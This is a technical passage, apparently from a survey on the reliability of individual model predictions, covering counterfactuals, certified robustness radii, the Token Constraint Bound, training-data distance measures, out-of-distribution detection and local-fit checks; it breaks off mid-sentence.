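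### Searching for the change itself

A distance does not tell a user what would have to change. A counterfactual search does, because it looks for an actual input that is as similar as possible to the original and receives a different output:

$$\min_{x' \in A}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

Here f is the model's decision, d measures the size of the change, and A is the set of changes allowed in the search. If A contains only changes to features that someone could have mismeasured, the search shows whether a measurement error could have produced the output. If A contains only changes to features that could really change, the search shows what would lead to a different output in future.

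A linear model might give a patient a 0.9 probability of being at high risk. Its log-odds rise by 1.9 for every ten years of age and by 0.6 for every 5 mmHg of blood pressure, which we'll assume is the typical error of a reading. If ten years and 5 mmHg each count as one unit, the smallest change that would reverse the output is 1.1 units, with the patient 10.5 years younger and their blood pressure 1.7 mmHg lower. The patient's date of birth is on record, so measurement error could not account for this change. With age held fixed, the blood pressure would have to be 18 mmHg lower, or 3.7 times the typical error, to reverse the output. The output is therefore much less vulnerable to measurement error than the distance of 1.1 suggests.

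A doctor can act on this result by repeating the blood pressure reading. The search does not show how much of the uncertainty comes from each feature, which requires other methods. It also describes only the model. Lowering the patient's blood pressure by 18 mmHg would reverse the output, but the model may not have learned whether this would lower the patient's actual risk.

The permitted changes must also make sense together. A search that lowers a patient's weight but leaves the body mass index unchanged produces an impossible patient. Scher and Trügler note that counterfactuals and adversarial examples solve the same mathematical problem, so an unrestricted search on an X-ray may return scattered, invisible pixel changes. These would show that the classifier is fragile but would give a radiologist nothing to check.

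Search algorithms usually only approximate the smallest change that would reverse the output. A counterfactual proves that a change of its size is enough, but a smaller one may exist. Likewise, a search that finds no counterfactual doesn't prove that none exists.

A counterfactual also doesn't show how likely its change is. Scher and Trügler propose estimating this with a flip rate, drawing the variations at random from a probability distribution of the likely errors in that particular input. They tried it on a neural network that uses ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria will be below 10 km. The weather dataset includes ten alternative versions of each hour's conditions, which they used to estimate how uncertain each variable was and how the errors were related.

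For many of the forecasts, the output almost never changed, and none had more than a 50% chance of its output changing. Distances to the boundary could not have shown how likely a change was. The two measures also ranked some cases differently on two standard datasets, one of flowers and one of radar signals. An insurer could use such a check when a rejected customer disputes a decision, or to identify fragile decisions in advance and refer them to a human. However, the method needs a realistic description of the errors, and sampling becomes impractical for inputs with very many independent values.

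### A guaranteed radius

None of these methods rules out a smaller reversing change that the calculation missed. Randomized smoothing can do so, at the cost of replacing the original model. One adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the model on many noisy copies and outputs the most common class. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives this class. With two classes, the guarantee associated with *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) is that no change shorter than

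$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can reverse the majority vote. The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, and its value at 0.9 is 1.28. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The formula comes from the case where the boundary between the classes is flat. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the input, and moving the input that far would split the vote evenly. A flat boundary at right angles to the movement is the worst case, because for any other shape with the same p, the input has to move at least as far. The formula therefore uses stability under one kind of noise to guarantee a minimum distance to the nearest reversal.

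The guarantee applies to the majority vote, so a single run of the original model may still flip within the radius. It also requires an estimate of p. If the model gives the same output for each of 100 noisy copies, one can claim with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.38 for σ = 0.25. The same result on 1,000 copies raises the radius to 0.62. More noise does not necessarily increase the radius. Doubling σ to 0.5 would double it if p stayed at 0.9, but if the extra noise lowers p to 0.74, the radius stays at 0.32.

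A radius of 0.32 is also small in everyday terms. If the image's 3,072 values lie between 0 and 1, brightening every value by two of the usual 255 steps would be hard to see, but the change would have a total length of 0.43, which is outside the guarantee. The output may well stay the same, since the radius is only a lower limit on the change needed to reverse it. The guarantee also doesn't show that the output is correct, since a classifier that labels every mole as benign would have an unlimited radius.

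*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes these guarantees beyond normally distributed noise. This matters for text because words are discrete, so "approve" can't be shifted a tenth of the way towards "reject".

### Language models and the Token Constraint Bound

Instead of changing the words of a prompt, one can change the numbers that a language model computes from them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, do this with the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model calculates its probabilities for the next token. The model has a vector w for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies each vector by the hidden state to get a raw score and rescales the scores into probabilities, written o. The Token Constraint Bound (TCB) is

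$$\delta_{\text{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i o_i^2\,\lVert w_i - \mu\rVert^2}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_i o_i w_i$$

The denominator measures how fast the probabilities as a whole respond to changes in the hidden state. To a first approximation, a change shorter than the TCB moves the list of probabilities by at most ε. Liu and colleagues present the TCB as a safety margin for the model's top choice.

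The formula does not quite measure that margin, as a case with only two tokens shows. The final step from hidden state to raw scores is linear, so one can calculate the exact distance at which the top token changes. It is the log-odds divided by the distance between the two token vectors. If the vectors are one unit apart and ε is 1, the values are:

| Probabilities of the two tokens | Exact distance to a flip | TCB |
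|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.41 | 2.95 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 2.20 | 7.86 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 4.60 | 71.4 |

At an exact tie, the slightest change alters which token ranks first, but the TCB is still 2.83. This is because ε limits the combined change in all the probabilities, and two nearly equal tokens can swap places with hardly any change. Liu and colleagues set ε to 1 throughout and use the TCB only for relative comparisons, which is sensible because two lists of probabilities can never be more than 1.41 apart.

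The tests of the TCB mainly used Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, a small model by current standards. Across 309 varied prompts, the TCB had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of tokens sharing the probability. The predictions that looked most stable were therefore those with the probability spread most widely, because when many tokens share it, each squared term in the formula is tiny and the TCB is large. Across 360 prompts with confident predictions, this correlation was only 0.08, and the TCB instead rose with the gap between the top two raw scores (a correlation of 0.62). A high TCB can therefore mean either that the top token is far ahead or that the probability is spread over many tokens.

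Liu and colleagues also rewrote prompts to raise both accuracy and the TCB. On hard questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, mean accuracy rose from 40 to 70%, and worst-case accuracy under small changes to the prompt rose from 15 to 30%. They compared this with choosing prompts that made the right answer more probable. Mean accuracy was almost the same (72 and 70%), but worst-case accuracy was 65% with the TCB and 40% without it. This suggests the TCB could help developers choose prompts, but the evidence is thin because they describe the first set of figures as illustrative of the trends they observed, and they selected the prompts for accuracy as well as the TCB.

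The results are discouraging for using TCB to judge an individual answer. Before any rewriting, the average TCB was 772 on MMLU questions that the model answered with 90% accuracy and 1,983 on those it answered with 40% accuracy. In a case study, the model had to work out how many branches Felix trimmed per tree if he earned $60 at $0.25 a branch and trimmed 12 trees. It always gave the right answer, 20, with a TCB of 8.2. After Liu and colleagues added the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week, accuracy fell to zero and the TCB rose to 47. Six further versions of the prompt with this remark also led to wrong answers, with TCB values between 10 and 49,450, so the right answer was the least stable of the eight.

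### Is an easily reversed output probably wrong?

Felix's problem is a single example. Image classifiers show the opposite pattern, in which wrong outputs tend to be much easier to reverse than correct ones. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, estimated the smallest change that would reverse each output, measured by the largest change to any one input value. For a standard classifier, the median was 0.00089 for correct outputs and 0.00017 for wrong ones.

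Distance from the decision boundary was a better warning of error than the ordinary confidence score in some tests but not others. Yan and Weng trained networks to keep correct outputs far from the boundary and wrong ones close to it, then compared both signals on the same networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the distance separated wrong from right outputs with an AUROC of 0.959, against 0.937 for the confidence score. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the confidence score did better (0.868 against 0.847).

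The distance doesn't need to be exact for this purpose. On CIFAR-10, a version based on the first-order formula had an AUROC of 0.957 and processed 825 images per second, while a more careful search had an AUROC of 0.963 and processed 18 images per second. The first-order formula's errors matter more to someone who needs to know the actual size of the change.

Even where the signal works well, most of the outputs that a small change would reverse can be correct. The CIFAR-10 network was right 97.6% of the time, and a threshold that caught 95% of its errors also caught 13.7% of its correct outputs. Out of 10,000 images, 228 of the 240 errors and about 1,335 correct outputs would fall below the threshold, so roughly 85% of the outputs below it would be right.

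Some correct outputs ought to be easy to reverse. Doctors commonly define obesity as a body mass index of at least 30, so a model that applies this rule perfectly will classify someone with an index of 30.1 as obese and someone with an index of 29.9 as not obese. A model that gave the same answer for both would be wrong about one of them. When a small change reverses an output, a user can therefore ask whether the right answer changes too. If it does, the case is borderline. If it doesn't, as with invisible changes to a photograph of a mole, at least one of the outputs is wrong, though not necessarily the original.

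A borderline case can still deserve a warning when the input is uncertain. If the index of 30.1 has a standard error of 0.5, there is about a 42% chance that the true value is below 30, assuming that nothing else is known about the person. The model has applied the rule correctly, so a second measurement would reduce this uncertainty but further training would not.

A given distance does not mean the same thing for every model either. Yan and Weng also used adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately altered examples. The median distance rose to 0.0033 for correct outputs and 0.00049 for wrong ones, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.82. A variant of this training instead lowered the median for correct outputs to 0.00025. The typical wrong output of the more robust model therefore took about twice as large a change to reverse as the typical correct output of the less robust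 one, so a threshold has to be set separately for each model.

An output can also be hard to reverse because the input is absurd. Suppose a nurse types the blood pressure of the patient in the earlier example as 1,300 instead of 130. The extra zero adds 140 to the log-odds and moves the patient about 70 units farther from the boundary, so the output looks almost impossible to reverse. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) objects to using distance from a linear boundary as confidence because inputs with extreme values tend to lie far from any such boundary. It proposes comparing an input with known examples of each class instead, because an extreme input is about equally far from all of them.

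## Distance from the training data: has the model seen cases like this?

The mistyped blood pressure of 1,300 can pass all the checks described so far, even though no patient in the training data had a reading near it. Distributional deviation measures how far a new input is from the inputs in the training data. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the right answer, and the simplest versions don't require the model either.

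### From range checks to distances

A range check records the smallest and largest value of each feature in the training data and flags any input outside these limits. It catches the reading of 1,300 but misses a five-year-old who weighs 90 kg, because the training data probably include some five-year-olds and some people who weigh 90 kg. A convex hull, the tightest convex shape around the training cases, would catch this child, but it also includes the space between groups. If a hospital trained a model on children under ten and adults over 60, many 30-year-olds would fall inside the hull and not be flagged.

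The distance to the nearest training case is large for both the heavy child and the 30-year-old. To calculate it, one has to combine features with different units, such as years and kilograms, usually by dividing each feature by its standard deviation. This still ignores how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes that into account. It measures how far an input x lies from the mean μ of the training data, relative to how widely the data spread in that direction:

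$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. Height and arm span, for example, might have a correlation of 0.9. Someone two standard deviations above average on both is then 2.1 units from the mean, while someone two above average in height and two below in arm span is 8.9 units away. If the distance ignored correlation, both people would be 2.8 units from the mean.

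The Mahalanobis distance works best when the data form a single elliptical cloud. The hospital's 30-year-olds lie between its two age groups, perhaps close to the overall mean, so this distance could make them look typical. If the model sorts inputs into classes, one can calculate a mean for each class and use the distance to the nearest mean.

Shifting a photograph slightly to one side changes most of its pixel values but not its content, so researchers often measure the distance between images in a neural network's feature space rather than comparing pixels directly. The features leave out many irrelevant differences between images, but they can also leave out the differences that would show an input to be unfamiliar.

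### The dissimilarity index and the area of applicability

Environmental scientists can often measure distance in the original variables, because their models may use only a dozen or two, such as rainfall and temperature. They take measurements at a limited number of sites, train a model to predict the results from climate or satellite data, and then apply it to a whole continent or the world. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) mentions a global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) that includes predictions for central Africa and north-eastern Asia, although the model had no training data from either region. The paper proposes a dissimilarity index (DI) that measures how different each point on such a map is from the training data.

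The distance calculation first standardizes each variable by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. It then multiplies each variable by its importance in the model, for example how much shuffling its values increases the squared error. In Meyer and Pebesma's main example, importance ranged from 1.5 to 12, so a difference of one standard deviation counted eight times as much in the most important variable as in the least important one.

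The index of a new point k is its distance d to the nearest training point, divided by the average distance between all pairs of training points:

$$\text{DI}_k = \frac{d_k}{\bar d}$$

In one example, a new point is 114.05 units from the nearest training point, and the average distance between training points is 124.1, so the index is 0.92. An index of zero means the new point has the same values as a training point. An index above 1 means it is farther from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average.

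The threshold comes from cross-validation, in which developers divide the training data into parts called folds, hold out one fold at a time and test a model trained on the others. Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index of every training point using only neighbours from other folds, so each value measures how different the point was from the data used to train the model tested on it. They discard outliers, which are values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) above the 75th percentile. The largest remaining value is the threshold, and the area of applicability (AOA) includes all places with an index at or below it.

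Inside the area of applicability (AOA), the model's average error should be about the same as its cross-validation error. That error may be large, so a poor model can have a large AOA.

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on simulated data because they needed to know the true value at every point on the map. In each of 972 simulations, they generated a response from six climate variables across Europe and trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 25 to 100 sites. The error inside the area of applicability (AOA) was on average similar to the cross-validation error, and the error outside it was considerably higher. In one example with 50 sites and a response between 0 and 1, the root mean squared error (RMSE) was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the AOA and 0.44 outside it.

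In that example, the differences between the predictions of the forest's 500 trees were a poor substitute for distance. Their pattern across Europe did not match that of the true errors, whereas the index correlated with those errors at 0.71 (0.62 without the importance weights). A decision tree gives the same prediction for all values beyond its last split, so the trees' predictions don't move further apart as an input becomes more extreme.

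The index was less useful for predicting how error varied within the AOA. Meyer and Pebesma used it to estimate the error at each point there. Across the 972 simulations, these estimates had an average R² of only 0.21 with the true error, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The simulations therefore give more support for using the index to flag unfamiliar places than for using it to rank familiar ones by likely error.

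The size of the AOA also depends on how developers choose the folds. Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 sites in 50 tight clusters and first assigned the sites to folds at random. Nearly every held-out site then had close neighbours in the training folds, so the cross-validation RMSE was only 0.019, but most of Europe fell outside the AOA. When they held out whole clusters, the RMSE rose to 0.036 and the AOA became much larger. The true RMSE was 0.022 inside the first AOA and 0.046 inside the second, roughly in line with the cross-validation estimates. A user therefore needs to know the estimated error for the AOA as well as whether a place is inside it.

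The AOA also depends on how the threshold is set and whether variables are transformed. In the preprint, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training points' index values, which gave 0.59 instead of 0.64 in the example with 50 sites. They also point out that replacing a variable such as rainfall with its logarithm would strongly affect the AOA but not a random forest's predictions.

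### Counting the similar cases

The index uses only the nearest training point. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, illustrate this flaw with two new points that have the same index. One has eight similar training cases around it, and the other has only one. If that single case were a faulty measurement, no other similar case would support the second prediction, but its index would be as reassuring as the first point's.

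They therefore count all the training points that are close enough. The local point density (LPD) of a new point is the number of training points whose distance, divided by the same average as before, does not exceed the AOA threshold:

$$\text{LPD}_k = \#\{\,i : d(k,i)/\bar d \le \text{threshold}\,\}$$

A point outside the AOA has an LPD of zero, and the two points in the illustration have values of eight and one.

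Schumacher and colleagues tested the LPD on another simulated response across Europe, with 100 training points in each of two designs. In the random design, they drew the sites independently. In the clustered design, they placed ten sites in each of ten clusters. They then used cross-validation to predict the RMSE for different values of the index or the LPD, and compared these predictions with the true RMSE inside the AOA:

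| | Random sites | Clustered sites |
|---|---|---|
| True RMSE, whole map | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| True RMSE inside the AOA | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| Share of the map inside the AOA | 90.1% | 96.1% |
| Agreement with true RMSE, index (R²) | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Agreement with true RMSE, LPD (R²) | 0.74 | 0.71 |

In the random design, leaving out the unfamiliar tenth of the map cut the RMSE by more than half. The figures imply that this tenth had an RMSE of about 0.29 and accounted for roughly four-fifths of the map's total squared error.

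The LPD agreed better with the true RMSE than the index did in both designs. These R² values are for groups of places with similar index or LPD values, so they are weak evidence of how well either measure predicts the error at a single place. The groups also differ between the two measures, which makes the comparison less direct. Using the LPD instead of the index reduced the typical gap between predicted and true RMSE from 0.013 to 0.011 in the random design and from 0.030 to 0.020 in the clustered one. Counting neighbours therefore seems most useful when the training data are unevenly spread, although the LPD also greatly overestimated the error in some parts of the clustered map.

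Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation favours this kind of signal. The simulated response depended almost entirely on the predictors, so most errors came from gaps in the training data. They expect a weaker relationship between the signal and the error when the model lacks important predictors. For example, the number of plant species in a forest may depend on past logging that no climate variable records, so even a hundred training sites with the same climate would not reveal it.

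They also applied the LPD to a real model of plant species richness in South America, trained on 703 sites. The western Amazon had a low index but few similar training sites, so the expected errors there were larger based on the LPD than based on the index. Without a complete map of the true values, nobody can check which was closer to the actual errors.

The same LPD value can mean different things for different models. The average LPD across the map was 18 in the random design and 31 in the clustered one, even though the clustered design had the larger error inside its AOA. The clustered design's folds were farther apart, which probably gave it a looser threshold for similarity. The LPD also doesn't measure local fit, which is how accurate the model was on the similar cases.

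Chemists developed a similar concept, the applicability domain, for models that predict a molecule's properties, such as toxicity, from its structure. Meyer and Pebesma cite this similarity, and in their preprint they mention chemical methods from 2013 and 2016 that use several nearest neighbours or the local density of training data, rather than only the single nearest case.

### Unfamiliar inputs to neural networks

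In neural network research, out-of-distribution detection tries to identify inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. In a covariate shift, such as when a hospital replaces its scanner, the correct label is still one of the model's classes, and the model may well predict it. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class, such as a disease absent from the training data, so every answer the model can give is wrong.

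Detectors are often compared by their false positive rate at 95% (FPR@95), which is the share of unfamiliar inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Random scores would give 95%, and a perfect detector would give zero.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports 655 unfamiliar images in ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for training and testing image classifiers. Each had an ImageNet label but showed something else, such as a freshwater fish labelled as an electric ray. The researchers tried 21 detectors on eight classifiers. Versions of the Mahalanobis distance did best for six of the classifiers, but even the best combination of detector and classifier accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images.

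This test is unusually hard because the people who labelled ImageNet had already mislabelled every image in it. For the classifier that did best across benchmarks, the FPR@95 was 3.8 times as high here as on NINCO, an earlier set of unfamiliar images. Detectors can therefore be useful for moderately unfamiliar images but still miss most of those that closely resemble a known class.

### Why a classifier can miss what it has never seen

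Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better detectors cannot fully solve this problem. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart, which may not be enough to recognize other classes.

Researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A different distance measure would not help much, because the features lack the necessary information.

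Even when the features contain this information, a detector may not be able to use it. Li and colleagues measured how much of this information was available by training a linear classifier on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. They also selected the directions in feature space that best separated the two groups. On four networks trained on ImageNet, using only these directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so developers can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

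A classifier can give a familiar image low confidence because more than one label is right, as with a photograph of both a desk and a computer. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs that had several valid labels with images from new classes, confidence-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifier can also be confident about things it has never seen. Its scores for images of striped textures were indistinguishable from its scores for familiar images. Across 14 models, detectors based on confidence had an average FPR@95 of over 60%.

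The same happened with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Its FPR@95 on SNLI, a second collection of sentence pairs, was above 95%, which is no better than random scoring. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have answered many of the accepted inputs correctly. A detector can therefore miss a new source of data without putting the user at much risk.

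Li and colleagues also examined several proposed remedies:

- **Model disagreement.** With more training data, the plausible models become more alike and disagree less, even though a new class is just as unfamiliar as before. In their experiment, detection got worse as the amount of training data grew.
- **An extra class for "anything else".** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.
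- **Training for low confidence on unfamiliar images.** This improved detection on most tests of new classes. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, where the model should have kept working.

### Replies to the argument

The argument rules out a general guarantee, but a detector may still work well for the unfamiliar inputs that a particular model receives. Some reported failures also come from errors in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents in which a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than chance. The supposedly unfamiliar class was memos, which had been left in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the models, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937.

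These corrected figures are good enough to be useful, but they don't refute Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings without this error, a linear classifier that had access to the unfamiliar examples separated them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such access matched it. Li and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. The information needed to separate unfamiliar examples is often there, but fitting a detector only to familiar data doesn't show where it is.

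A more constructive reply is to use features from a network that was not trained only for the task at hand. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, explain why this should matter for specialized models. If every training image is an X-ray, the fact that an image is an X-ray does nothing to distinguish one disease from another. They prove that a classifier with maximally compressed features would lose this information completely:

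$$I(x_d;\, z) = 0$$

Here x_d stands for the features that mark the domain (such as "X-ray"), z is the network's internal representation, and I is the mutual information between them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't compress their features this far, but the loss of domain information can still be severe. Models trained on medical images had an FPR@95 of 53% on handwritten digits, even though anyone could tell a digit from a medical scan.

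Their remedy has two stages. The first compares the input with the training images in the feature space of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large and varied collection of images. It rejects any input that is farther from its neighbours than 99% of the training images are from theirs. The second applies an ordinary detector to the specialized classifier's own features.

The two stages are meant to cover different failures. On images from other domains, the DINOv2 features had an FPR@95 of 0.9%, compared with 38.9% for a pretrained classifier fine-tuned on the specialized data. On new classes within the same domain, the rates were 79.7% for the DINOv2 features and 61.8% for the fine-tuned classifier. Using both stages can therefore stop a photograph of a cat from reaching an X-ray model, but is much less likely to stop an X-ray showing a disease absent from the training data.

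A larger network does not remove the limit either. Li and colleagues tested a giant version of DINOv2 on new classes that resemble ImageNet's. Even a linear classifier that had access to the unfamiliar images fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. They agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps, but found that it adds the missing information very slowly.

Developers can also try to preserve more information during training. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that training a model to pack each class into a tight cluster harms the detection of unfamiliar inputs, although one might expect it to make them stand out. It recommends using the Mahalanobis distance on features from several layers, after rescaling them to the same length. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a severe loss of feature dimensions in networks trained on a single domain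 and proposes using a second network to guide the training.

### When the training data are unknown or too broad

Outsiders usually can't calculate how far a question is from a large language model's training data, because the developer hasn't published the data. Even with access, finding the closest training example might not tell us much. The training text is so broad that it contains something similar to almost any question, but a close match doesn't mean that the model learned the right answer. Researchers therefore use substitutes for this distance.

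One is perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds a text. For a text of T tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\Bigr)$$

where p is the probability the model gave to each token in view of the preceding ones. If every token had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4, and at 0.01 it would be 100. Typing errors and rare names raise perplexity even when the subject is familiar. A false claim in common words can have a low perplexity.

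Li and colleagues give a more general reason for caution. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x comes from another distribution depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{other distribution})}{p(x)}$$

A model of familiar data gives only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which divides an input's probability density under the unfamiliar distribution by its density under the familiar one. In their example, both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, but the familiar inputs have a mean of 0 and the unfamiliar ones a mean of 2. Flagging the least probable inputs under the familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging the highest values gives 0.92, because very low values are rare among familiar inputs but even rarer among unfamiliar ones. Choosing the better rule requires some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs look like.

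Models that connect images with text allow another substitute. Their training data are also extremely broad, so developers define what counts as familiar with a list of class names. They add a second list of names for other things and calculate how much of the image's similarity belongs to the first list:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} e^{\,\text{sim}(x,c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{\,\text{sim}(x,c)/\tau} + \sum_{m} e^{\,\text{sim}(x,m)/\tau}}$$

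The index c runs over the familiar names and m over the others. The constant τ, usually 0.01, magnifies small differences. If the picture of the freshwater fish had a similarity of 0.25 to the familiar name "electric ray" and 0.27 to "barb" on the second list, and no other name came close, the score would be 0.12 and a detector would probably flag the picture. Without "barb" or a similar name on the second list, the score would be close to 1.

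The result therefore depends on the second list. One common method keeps only the names least similar to the familiar classes, which tends to remove the similar classes that are hardest to detect. Another asks a language model to suggest plausible unfamiliar classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested both kinds of list on their 655 images with the detectors described above, and no combination had an FPR@95 below 51%.

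A third substitute is a smaller collection of texts chosen to represent familiar inputs. One can then measure a new input's nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance from that collection in the language model's feature space. *AP-OOD* (2026) compares both distances with perplexity and entropy on a summarization model, using the news articles the model was trained to summarize as the familiar set. The paper's own method can also learn from examples of unfamiliar text, with a broad collection of web pages representing the unfamiliar inputs the model might receive. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that large language models can detect unfamiliar text well without further training, and that training them on the familiar set can improve the results.

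As with images, unfamiliar text is hardest to detect when it resembles the training data. Balachandran trained language models on posts from online discussion groups but left out the group about Mac hardware. Detectors distinguished its posts from familiar ones with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.60, perhaps because the collection also has a group about PC hardware. A linear classifier with access to the missing group reached 0.88.

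Distance from a chosen collection also means something different from distance from the training data. A law firm might compare each new contract with 2,000 contracts on which its lawyers have already checked a language model's answers. A Norwegian lease could be far from all of them even if the model was trained on thousands of Norwegian leases. The large distance would show that the lawyers have never checked the model on a similar contract, but not that the model is likely to be wrong about the lease.

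## Local fit and model disagreement: would another model agree?

Suppose the law firm's next contract closely resembles 20 of those its lawyers have checked. If the model was wrong about 12 of the 20, the lawyers should distrust its answer on the new contract. In *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, Schulam and Saria (2019) judge a single prediction by two criteria from 1992. Density requires the training data to contain cases similar to the new one, and local fit requires the model to have been accurate on those cases. The distance to the nearest training case tests only density.

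### Looking at the most similar cases

*Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (Han, Leeuwenburg and Murphy, 2024) tests the local fit criterion on hourly weather forecasts for 11 Australian sites. Its models, built from many decision trees, correct the output of a conventional forecasting system for local conditions. For each new forecast, the criterion averages the model's absolute errors on the three most similar cases in nine weeks of training data. It flags the forecast if this average is more than twice the 90th percentile of all training errors. For example, if 90% of the training errors were below 1 °C, a forecast would be flagged when the average error on its three similar cases was above 2 °C.

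The flag seems to have been a weak warning. Han and colleagues report that flagged forecasts had an RMSE "0.6-1.5 times greater than average", which could mean a ratio to the average or an increase over it. It is probably a ratio, because they give a range of 1.1 to 1.5 times "as high" for all their flags combined. If so, the flagged forecasts at one or more sites were more accurate than usual.

Larger groups of similar cases worked better. Han and colleagues also trained a single decision tree to find conditions in which the model made large errors, such as a certain range of wind speeds at a certain time of day. The tree flagged 7.3% of forecasts, and on the same reading their RMSE was 1.1 to 1.7 times the average. With only three neighbours, one bad measurement can trigger a flag.

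A flag also doesn't show that a better forecast is available. On 15 January 2023, the system flagged its corrected forecast of the minimum temperature, even though it was closer to the observed value than the conventional forecast.

Both checks use errors on the training data, where models usually do better than on new cases. A model that had memorized its training data would have no error on any neighbour, so it would pass every time. Developers can avoid this by using cross-validation errors instead.

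### When only the data are available

Someone who has the training data but not the model can't calculate its errors. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, propose distrust measures for this situation. They estimate one probability that the new case is an outlier, P_o, and another that it lies in an uncertain region, P_u, where similar cases have different labels. They then combine the two:

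$$\text{strong distrust} = P_o P_u, \qquad \text{weak distrust} = P_o + P_u - P_o P_u$$

Strong distrust is high only if both problems are present, while either one is enough for weak distrust. The formulas assume that the two problems are independent.

To estimate P_o, Shahbazi and Asudeh compare the new case's distance from its k-th nearest neighbour with the same distance for every training case. In their example, the new case is farther from its second neighbour than 90% of the training cases are from theirs. Combined with an expert's belief that about 20% of the data are outliers, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this gives a P_o of 0.84. With two classes, P_u is the entropy of the neighbours' labels, measured in bits so that an even split gives 1. If eight of ten neighbours had one label and two had the other, P_u would be 0.72, strong distrust 0.61 and weak distrust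 0.96. If all ten had the same label, strong distrust would be zero and weak distrust 0.84.

P_u measures how mixed the neighbours' labels are, not how well the model fits locally. If ten neighbours with a body mass index close to 30 are evenly divided between obese and not obese, P_u is 1 even if the model classifies all ten correctly. If all the neighbours have the same label, P_u is 0 even if the model gets every one wrong.

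In Shahbazi and Asudeh's tests on simulated data and seven real data sets, models generally did worse on cases with higher distrust. The researchers deliberately included many unusual cases by spreading test points evenly over the possible inputs or by moving outliers from the training data to the test data. This makes the relationship easier to see, but distrust measures would probably be less informative on a normal stream of cases, where outliers are rare.

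### Retraining without retraining

All these checks depend on which distance measure is chosen. Schulam and Saria's method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), derives similarity from the model itself. It estimates how much a prediction would change if the developers had trained the model on another sample from the same source.

The classic way to find out is the bootstrap. From n training cases, one draws n cases at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. One then trains a new model on this sample, repeats the process perhaps 100 times and measures the spread of the predictions. RUE replaces the repeated training with an approximation:

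$$\theta^* \approx \hat\theta - H^{-1} L\,(w - \mathbf{1})$$

The vector θ̂ contains the trained model's parameters, and w counts how often the new sample includes each case. Each column of L is the gradient of one case's loss, which describes how that case's error changes with the parameters. The Hessian matrix H describes the curvature of the total loss. Drawing a case twice shifts the parameters towards a better fit for that case, while omitting it removes its influence. The loss has high curvature along parameters that the data determine precisely, so these parameters move little. One calculates θ* for each sample, uses it to make a prediction and takes the variance of the predictions across samples.

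Schulam and Saria show that with many training cases this variance is approximately

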